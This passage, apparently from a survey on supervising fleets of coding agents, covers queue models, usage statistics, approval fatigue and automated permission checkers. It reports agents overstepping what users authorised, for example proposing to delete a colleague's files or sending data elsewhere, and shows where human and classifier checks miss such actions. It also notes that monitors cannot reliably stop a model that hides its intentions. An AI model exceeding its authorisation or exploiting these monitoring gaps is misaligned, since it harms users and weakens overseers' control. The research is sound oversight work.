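Suppose each answer from the person and each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time. A successful search then saves 3, so searching is worthwhile until its chance of success falls below 3.3%, which happens after five failures. If the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If the penalty is 8, it should ask only after three failed searches.

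Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can be better off asking a person sooner when it has other work to do. Searching for the answer takes time away from that work, but waiting for a reply doesn't. An agent with nothing else to do loses time while it waits, so it may as well search first. In one of their examples, a single search settles whether the answer is in the records, and adding one period of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions also makes the person answer more often in this example, even though it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the person's time.

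### Why a ranking of separate agents fails

One way to manage the queue is to score each agent on its own task and answer the highest score first. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) studies a robot version of this problem, treating the robots as a "restless bandit", a set of processes that keep changing whether or not the operator attends to them. Methods for such problems often compute a priority index for each process separately. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score always gives the best order in their model, because an agent that can search might not need the person after all.

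The proof uses three tasks. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and the records have a 75% chance of containing its answer. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance that its answer is in the records. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can resolve it. The person is always available, one search settles whether the records contain the answer, and the other costs are small.

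When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A while B searches. The total cost is 6.100, against 6.135 for answering B while A searches. When C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for a total cost of 7.360 instead of 7.650. A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will then need answers. A score based on each task alone cannot produce both orders, because A and B are the same in both cases.

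Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues drew 4,000 random sets of three tasks and kept the 3,942 in which one of two tasks should clearly be answered first. Adding the third task reversed that order in 2.0% of them and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. A simple ranking is therefore often good enough for choosing between two questions. The other agents matter more when deciding whether to ask or to search.

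### Charging agents for shared attention

The best policy for a set of tasks can in principle be computed exactly, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' alternative, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, solves only small problems exactly: each task with the person to itself, and each pair of tasks sharing the person. The difference gives a price for every pair:

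price of i and j = cost when they share the person − cost of i alone − cost of j alone

The policy estimates the penalty for any situation by adding the penalties for each task and each pair of tasks. In each period, it chooses the action with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future penalties. The penalty for an agent's question therefore includes the delay it causes the other agents.

Suppose A, B and C have all searched without success, so only the person can help. If each task had the person to itself, the costs would be 4.1, 1.1 and 0.6, or 5.8 in total. When two such tasks share the person, the less urgent one waits a period longer, so each pair adds the lower of its two delay costs, which is 1 for A and B and 0.5 for each pair with C. This brings the estimate to 7.8, which is the true cost. The estimate is also exact whenever at most two questions remain unresolved, and is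 an approximation in other cases. If no search can succeed, the policy's cost is never more than twice the optimum.

A set of 48 tasks requires 1,128 pair calculations, which took just over a second on a personal computer. Each decision after that took 44 milliseconds.

### How much the policy saves

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks, few enough to compute the optimum. The policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was 18.2% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 30.6% lower than that of asking in random order, and 28.7% lower than that of having each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask.

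With a few agents, nearly all of that saving comes from each agent properly weighing on its own whether to search or ask, rather than from coordination. A policy that made the same calculation without the pair prices, and so ignored the queue, did only about 1% worse on average.

Coordination matters more in large fleets. The policy without pair prices counts only how much a successful search benefits the agent that makes it. The pairwise policy uses pair prices to include the benefit to every other agent waiting for the person. In simulations with 48 tasks, the pairwise policy cost 12.1% less than the policy without pair prices, 59% less than always asking and 74% less than asking in random order. It also used about five fewer answers than the policy without pair prices.

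The study also includes a small test with language-model agents. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol handled sets of four purchasing tasks, each with an unstated limit on delivery time. Searches returned packets of six documents, mostly decoys such as drafts and superseded versions. A script played the person. The test covered four settings, with ten sets of tasks in each. When the person was available in a quarter of the periods and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11.2% compared with the policy without pair prices. In the other settings it saved between 0% and 2.5%. Ten sets is a small sample, and the saving varied widely between them, but the mathematical model predicts a similar saving, 9.4%.

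### Assumptions behind these results

In this model, the person's answers are always correct, and so are the results of successful searches. In the test with language models, the script always returned the true requirement, and the agents made no mistakes at any step, recognising all 91 packets that contained the requirement and rejecting all 276 that did not. Real project records contain outdated decisions that look current. The pairwise policy would be more exposed to these than a policy that asks more, because much of its advantage in large fleets comes from searching more. Wrong answers from a tired developer would do more harm to the policy that asks more. The agents in the model also never act on a guess, although a coding agent can often pick the likelier option and redo the work if it was wrong.

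The policy requires estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. When these estimates were wrong, its average gap to the optimum rose to at most 0.74%, but the gap reached 10.3% in individual cases. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the policy that ignores the queue did better.

The model also simplifies the person's time. Every answer takes one period, so there are no short questions to put first, and switching between tasks takes no extra time. The person's availability in one period doesn't affect their availability in the next, whereas real people tend to answer several questions in one session.

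Finally, the model covers requests for information, not for permission. An agent may find the right time zone in the issue history, but it can't find approval to delete a database there. For permission requests the chance of a successful search is zero, so agents can't shorten the queue by searching. If they also have no other work to do, the only improvement left is to put the most urgent request first.

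## How many agents people run in practice

Most people who use coding agents run one at a time. A developer whose agents need 4 minutes of help after every 20 minutes of work could run four or five at once, but few people outside the AI companies run that many.

### Overlapping agents in Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's count of how many Codex agents each user ran at once. Codex gives every task its own thread, and a turn is the work that follows one message from the user. Agents counted as concurrent when their turns ran in different threads and overlapped by at least 30 seconds. Each user's figure was the highest number of concurrent agents at any moment in the week before 11 June 2026.

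Among Codex users, 63.9% of those with personal accounts and 67.4% of those using an organisation's account never had two agents running at once. Most of the others never ran more than two. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of workers kept to one agent, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point in the week.

These figures are peaks. Someone who ran five agents at once for half a minute counts the same as someone who kept five running all week, so the average number running, which is what matters for throughput, must be lower.

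Johnston and colleagues also added up how long each person's agents ran in a day. The median OpenAI worker had 2.5 hours of agent work on 11 June, across all threads. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, 88% more than in early April. That could be about three agents running around the clock or about nine running through an eight-hour day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the heaviest users' hours as spread over several parallel agents. The daily totals don't show how much of the work happened at night.

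The running times are also somewhat rough. Johnston and colleagues removed pauses of more than 30 minutes, mostly cases where the agent was waiting for the user, but kept shorter ones. An agent that waits 20 minutes for an approval therefore probably counts as running. But they left out agents started by batch scripts, which are some of the least supervised.

Running many agents is unusually easy at OpenAI, where workers have no usage limits, know the models well and swap advice about using them. Outside the company, weekly users grew more than fivefold in five months, so many of those counted were beginners. The gap between the groups suggests that working habits, costs and access to company systems limit how many agents people run at least as much as the model does. But OpenAI sells Codex, and its usage data don't show whether people with five agents finished more work than people with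 one.

Outside users are handing over bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of people with personal accounts made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. A language model estimated those times from the text of the requests, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Bigger jobs should give people more time to start another agent while the first one works.

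### How long Claude Code runs between stops

Short turns probably partly explain why so few people overlap their agents. Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. Two 45-second turns overlap by at least 30 seconds only if the user starts the second within 15 seconds of the first, and someone who gets an answer that quickly has little reason to start another so soon.

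The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled in a few weeks and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The earlier rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that users were gradually trusting the agent with more, and that existing models could already work alone for longer than people let them.

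A later report from Anthropic (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026. By then, users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, but this figure doesn't measure how many agents they ran at once.

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. They also interrupted more often, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

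Anthropic interprets the change as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching, then stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and because Claude Code asks for approval by default, part of the change may just be people eventually changing the setting. The data on experience also cover only people who signed up after 19 September, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

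If Anthropic is right, this kind of supervision gets harder with every agent added. A developer has to notice that an agent has gone wrong before interrupting it, and a developer running ten agents watches only one at a time.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. Better models, better instructions and product changes could all have contributed.

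### From two agents to a dozen

Developers who write about running several agents mostly agree about what stops them from running more, although their numbers are far apart.

In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison had only recently come round to running several coding agents at once. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) called review the natural bottleneck and reported being able to handle only one significant change at a time. The other agents got work that needed little review. They built throwaway prototypes, explained how existing code worked, or fixed small things such as warnings about outdated functions. Willison also gave agents real changes after specifying them in detail, because checking code against one's own plan is much easier than working out the purpose of a stranger's code. Several of these agents ran without approvals, where Willison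 was confident that no malicious instructions could reach them.

Seven months later Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, put the right number for most people in the "low single digit". Starting twenty agents is easy, but someone still has to check what each one did and fit it together with the rest. Osmani appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about work that only partly runs in parallel. If s is the share of the work that has to go through the developer and n is the number of agents sharing the rest, then

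speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If the developer's judgement makes up a quarter of the work, eight agents finish it 2.9 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than four times as fast. Osmani advises delegating isolated tasks that need a person only at the end, and doing the hard design problems and strange bugs one at a time.

Rémy Duthu, an engineer at Mergify, which sells tools for merging code, reported running many more agents, up to a dozen, by June 2026 (*How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, 2026). In March, Duthu had advised against running more than two because each one kept needing answers, approvals or guidance, but found running up to a dozen less tiring than two had been.

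The change came partly from agents needing less help. Claude Code's auto mode spares the user most approval prompts, and an agent given a clear goal at the start could usually take a task from plan to tested code without stopping. Duthu thinks this alone would have allowed three or four agents. The rest of the increase came from a new screen that lists every session and shows which ones are waiting. Before that, Duthu had to check agents one by one, and once lost a session among forty terminal tabs when a reviewer's comments came back days later. Now each session has a readable name and stays pinned to the list until its code change is live.

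This fits the robot research fairly well. Auto mode lengthened the neglect time, while the screen reduced how long agents waited unnoticed and how long it took to recall what each was doing. Requests still overlap, and handling two at once is as hard as it was in March, but Duthu rarely sees more than two in the same five minutes.

However, Duthu's dozen agents are not comparable with the peaks in the Codex data. Many of the twelve are idle, because Duthu keeps sessions open after the agent has finished in case a reviewer asks for changes. The tasks were also often small. In three weeks Duthu closed about thirty issues, roughly two per working day, by handing each to an agent with a one-line instruction. Many were chores that had sat untouched for a month, such as rejecting an invalid character in a settings file, and Duthu admits that some may have deserved to wait.

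Review also got worse, because Duthu's colleagues have to read the fleet's extra pull requests. A fair measure of the autonomy premium would count their hours too. Mergify has responded by splitting changes into smaller pieces and having other agents criticise a draft before any person sees it. For simple changes, it is moving towards a lighter review, in which the reviewer reads the issue and the test, checks that the change does what the issue describes, and trusts the rest. Every pull request still gets a human review. Duthu doesn't yet know whether the lighter review is good enough, or whether the reviewing agents catch what a careful person would.

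Much of the difference between Willison's one significant change and Duthu's dozen sessions comes from task size and how closely each person reads the results. Better agents also account for some of it. Duthu's limit of two lasted about two months, and all these accounts are now at least six months old.

### Driverless cars and the people who answer them

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a much higher ratio of machines to people. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote-assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars.

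The figure is only a rough guide, because Waymo keeps its staffing ratio confidential and the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging. The distance driven gives a better idea of the load. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If the cars average 15 to 20 miles an hour, 1,200 to 1,600 are moving at any time, or about 17 to 23 for each person on duty.

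When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to a shared pool of staff and a free person answers, as Waymo explained in a letter to US senator Edward Markey. The staff don't drive or watch the cars. The questions range from whether a car is clean to how it could get around an obstacle. Answers take seconds, and the car may reject them. In the vast majority of cases, the car solves the problem before anyone replies. The requests are mostly non-blocking and the car can withdraw them, which makes them the least demanding kind for the person answering. A smaller US team, included in the 70, deals with collisions, police and towing.

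It's impossible to work out how busy these people are without knowing how often the cars need them. Senator Markey's staff asked seven companies, and all seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Simple arithmetic still gives a rough limit. If each answer takes 30 seconds, twenty moving cars that each need one every ten minutes would fill all of one person's time. Waymo's staff normally reply promptly, so the cars must need answers less often than that, or the answers must be quicker.

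Other companies plan for times when no staff are free. Zoox told the senator in a letter that it tracks how busy its staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. Osmani likewise advises matching the number of agents to what the reviewer can handle. An Aurora truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

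Quick answers can also be wrong. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car could have rejected that information.

The ratio dates from February. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) put the fleet at 3,500 cars in June, and Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) put it at roughly 4,000 in October. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile were falling and that staffing would change accordingly, so the number of cars per person may well have risen since.

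A ratio this high works only while the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and the spike in requests created a backlog. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them caused by ordinary traffic.

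The machine-repair model assumes that machines break down independently, but here hundreds of cars sent the same request within an hour. A fleet of coding agents could likewise stop all at once if a shared login expires. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests from its cars and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests about individual signals.

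## How well people check frequent requests, and how a program compares

A gate protects a project only if the person approving requests reads them. The queue models count every answer as good, so a developer does best in them by approving each request in two seconds without reading it. A dangerous command then gets through almost as easily as it would with no gate, and the agent still loses time waiting. People who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, which is usually called *approval fatigue*.

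### How approving becomes a habit

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two causes of alert fatigue in clinicians who use medical software. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through, or desensitised, having seen an alert so often that they stop reacting to it. Fewer requests or more staff should help with overload, but a developer with little work can still approve a prompt without reading it because it looks like many earlier ones.

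People can quickly become desensitised to repeated warnings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful with agents in the same way. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the check under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust, and the same may be true of an experienced user's decision to switch on automatic approval.

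Even alert people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. A developer looking for one bad command among hundreds of harmless ones has a similar task, but with text instead of images.

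Approval prompts often give the developer little information. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared how different systems ask for approval in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Plans and displays of changed lines carried the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, was among the least informative. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts. Because these reports cover only failures, they don't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

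A later review of the code may not catch a bad approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, a pull request wouldn't show that the agent had deleted a database.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest direct comparison of people and a program comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In auto mode, a program decides whether Claude Code may run a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The vendor recorded whether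 the tester approved the prompt.

The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other two cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Program blocked it | Program allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the command had needed approval from both the person and the program, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is just over half a percentage point more than the program would have caught alone.

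People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the program's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw the command sooner. People missed about 83% even early on, before a long session could have tired them, so habits from earlier work, the rarity of bad commands or the form of the prompt probably matter more than the number of prompts that day.

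The testers also had less reason to care than people doing real work, because they weren't working on their own projects and had no data to lose. Anthropic sells the program it was testing, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, which should be the easiest for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected. But the gap is very wide. If developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still catch only 54%.

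Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that a program is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison noted that the program still let 11% through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on malicious instructions.

### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one command in a thousand were dangerous. The same users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to everything.

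People are asked to approve plans less often than commands, and a plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole task in words. But someone may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't mean that people catch dangerous plans any better than dangerous commands. It does suggest that people make a real decision more often when they review a plan than when they review a command.

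People can also do much better than 13.6% on single actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Their prompts described each action in plain language, overreaching actions were common, and the whole study took about 11 minutes.

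For another 44 people, a model allowed eight of the harmless actions and sent them the other ten to approve or reject, including all seven that overstepped. This group spent about 12 seconds on each request and approved 46% of the overstepping actions, compared with 8 seconds and 40% in the first group. The difference in approvals could well be chance. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter here, although the sessions were too short to test fatigue. Some people may also have been happy with the extra actions. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

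### How automated approval works

Anthropic built auto mode as a series of checks, so that most actions never reach the slowest one:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which people can review and undo later.
2. For everything else, a language model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
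3. If the quick filter objects, the model looks at the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.

The model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so it judges the actions themselves. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If the agent is running without an interface for asking a person, the session ends instead.

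Adding the slower check reduces interruptions but lets through more actions that should be blocked. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. At that rate, an unattended agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, the full system missed 5.7%.

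OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Instead, a separate agent reviewed them, approving 713 and rejecting seven. After four of the rejections Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overstepping. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this agent doesn't guarantee security and won't reliably stop a model that hides its intentions.

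### Rules that nobody wrote down

Anthropic examined the misses among its 52 real cases and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but had wrongly treated something the user said as permission for more than the user meant.

Independent tests focused on this weakness give much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left unclear what the agent was allowed to touch, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of work and don't consider the two results contradictory.

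*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't mention that it may delete only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of forbidden actions like this one. They were not significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one, and using stronger models didn't reliably help.

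The checkers made these errors mostly because they lacked information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the rule to the request, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of forbidden actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. The rules helped the agents even more. In 384 new runs with the rules included, no agent proposed a forbidden action, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

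| Test | What made the action wrong | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 sessions | Clearly dangerous command | 89% |
| Anthropic, 52 real cases | Agent went beyond what the user wanted | 83% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The same, in artificial cases | 90% |
| Ji and colleagues | Limits left unclear on purpose | 19% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | Limits left unclear on purpose | 7–46% |
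| Yang and colleagues, rules added | Limits stated in full | 74–92% |

So the 89% applies to commands that look dangerous to anyone, and is weak evidence about commands that are wrong only because of something the user knows. The user has an advantage in catching those, but only if they read the prompt.

Writing the rules is harder than these results suggest. Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key, so the rules were always complete and correct. Yan asked 35 people to set a standing rule (always allow, never allow, or ask) for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when prompted about overstepping actions, they approved two thirds of them.

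Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the gap could arise if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode. It could also arise if people kept manual approval for riskier work.

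### Longer runs and more pull requests

Most people no longer start with Claude Code by approving every command. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By mid-November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by a script still begin with manual approval.

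Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Anthropic had earlier found that only 11% of stops at the end of a turn were requests for approval. The two figures probably count different things, since most permission prompts appear in the middle of a turn, so they need not conflict.

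A ninefold increase in neglect time allows a less than ninefold increase in the number of agents. Suppose an agent used to run for a minute between stops and each stop took the developer 20 seconds, giving a fan-out of 4. With nine minutes between stops, the fan-out would be 28 if each stop still took 20 seconds. But the program removes routine approvals and leaves questions about design and missing information. If those take two minutes each, the fan-out is only 5.5. An engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro told Vorwerck that three or four parallel sessions was normal with auto mode.

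The measured gain in output is even smaller. Anthropic reports that, among companies that have adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the comparison group, and selection could account for some or all of the difference. People who switch early may already use agents more, or have work better suited to agents. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more accepted work, particularly if agents split the work into smaller pieces. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, 25% is far less than the ninefold increase in run length, which suggests that waiting for permission was not the main limit on these developers' output.

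Some users keep manual approval for work where mistakes would do the most harm. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each command by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, and the Nuro engineer does the same before an agent posts comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and has said auto mode does not replace *careful* human review there. Its test with 1,053 testers compared auto mode with human review that mostly wasn't careful.

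### A reviewer who tires

If a program decides some requests and passes the rest to a person, someone has to set how many it passes on. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this choice. In the model, safety rises at first as the program passes on more requests, because it approves fewer dangerous actions itself. Safety then falls as the person tires and approves dangerous actions.

This is a simulation in which no real reviewer took part. Turan assumes that the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after n reviews is

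reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with every further one. From the 65th request on, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

After the first 25 requests, even a harmless request makes the reviewer less likely to catch later dangerous actions. If 20 dangerous actions follow it while reliability is still falling, it lowers the chance of catching each one by two percentage points, so the reviewer catches 0.4 fewer on average. Sending an extra action to the reviewer is worthwhile only if the chance of stopping something dangerous outweighs that loss.

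Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge, with risk scores from a language model:

| Reviews before tiring | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through | If the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan stresses that the fall in safety follows from the assumed curve. The exact percentages mean little outside this set of actions. Two thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, but most real actions are harmless, so a sensible program would normally send a far smaller share to a person. The labels are one person's judgement, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately.

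Anthropic's testers don't fit the curve well either. They caught about 17% early on, when Turan's simulated reviewer still catches everything. The simulated reviewer's attention also never recovers, although a real reviewer could take a break. Whether safety peaks, and where, depends on how steeply real reviewers' attention falls. Nobody has yet fitted the model to real reviewers.

### Supporting the reviewer instead

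In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept that people check agents badly, but blame the way companies design the job. They want companies to take reviewers' needs as seriously as the agents' abilities. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise agents practise the underlying work less, and so become worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are for the rare moments when they have to step in.

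They also see a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, tired reviewers reward smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later models then produce more of these, which makes careful checking even harder.

The proposed remedies include changes to the approval screen, which could prompt people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption behind an important approval. It could also group related actions so that a person judges them together. Employers could plant known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them, and give those who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. They could also have people do some of the work without AI, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from quick approvals, as someone with a target for merged pull requests would.

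Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. They agree that better tools would help, but don't think an interface can make up for long shifts or a reviewer who lacks the right expertise.

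The paper reviews other research and argues for a position, so it doesn't test whether these remedies work on agents' requests. Research on rare targets is discouraging about some of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to reduce misses in seven ways, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one worked: short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also caused more false alarms. By that evidence, planted errors would work best in bursts with immediate feedback, and a forced delay might achieve little. (The experiments used images, so commands may differ.)

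Most of the remedies also reduce throughput, because they make each answer take longer. In the nine-minute example, taking two minutes over each answer instead of 20 seconds cut the fan-out from 28 to 5.5. This reduction is easier to accept when a program has already handled the routine requests, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves want automatic checks to handle whatever needs no human judgement.

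Filtering should also help with the rarity of bad requests, since they will make up a larger share of those that still reach the person. But it gives the person less practice, and in Yan's study it didn't make people any stricter.

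## Approving requests in batches

Once a program handles the routine permissions, most of the remaining requests are questions, and the developer has to get back into an agent's task before answering one. Batching spreads this effort over several requests. Suppose the 4 minutes of interaction time in the earlier examples consist of 3 minutes to switch to a request and 1 minute to read it and decide. Answering five requests separately then takes 20 minutes, while answering them in one sitting takes 8 because the developer switches only once.

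### What a batch saves

Let s be the switching cost, r the reading cost and b the number of requests in a batch. Then

time per request = r + s/b

gain over single requests = (r + s) / (r + s/b)

Batching spreads the switching time, s, across the requests in a batch but doesn't reduce the reading time, r, for each one. However large the batch, each request still takes more than r minutes, so batching can't increase the number of requests handled per hour by more than a factor of (r + s)/r. With s = 3 and r = 1, that limit is 4. The developer can handle at most 15 requests an hour one at a time and 37.5 in batches of five, and no batch size reaches 60.

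This assumes that one switch is enough for the whole batch, which is plausible when all the requests concern the same piece of work. If they come from five agents on five different tasks, the developer puts their own work aside only once but still has to recall each task. For that case, the table's last column assumes that the requests share only 1 of the 3 minutes, so each takes 3 + 1/b minutes.

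| Requests in a batch | Minutes per request | Cap per hour | Cap if only 1 minute is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 24 | 17.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 37.5 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 46.2 | 19.4 |
| No limit | 1.0 | 60 | 20 |

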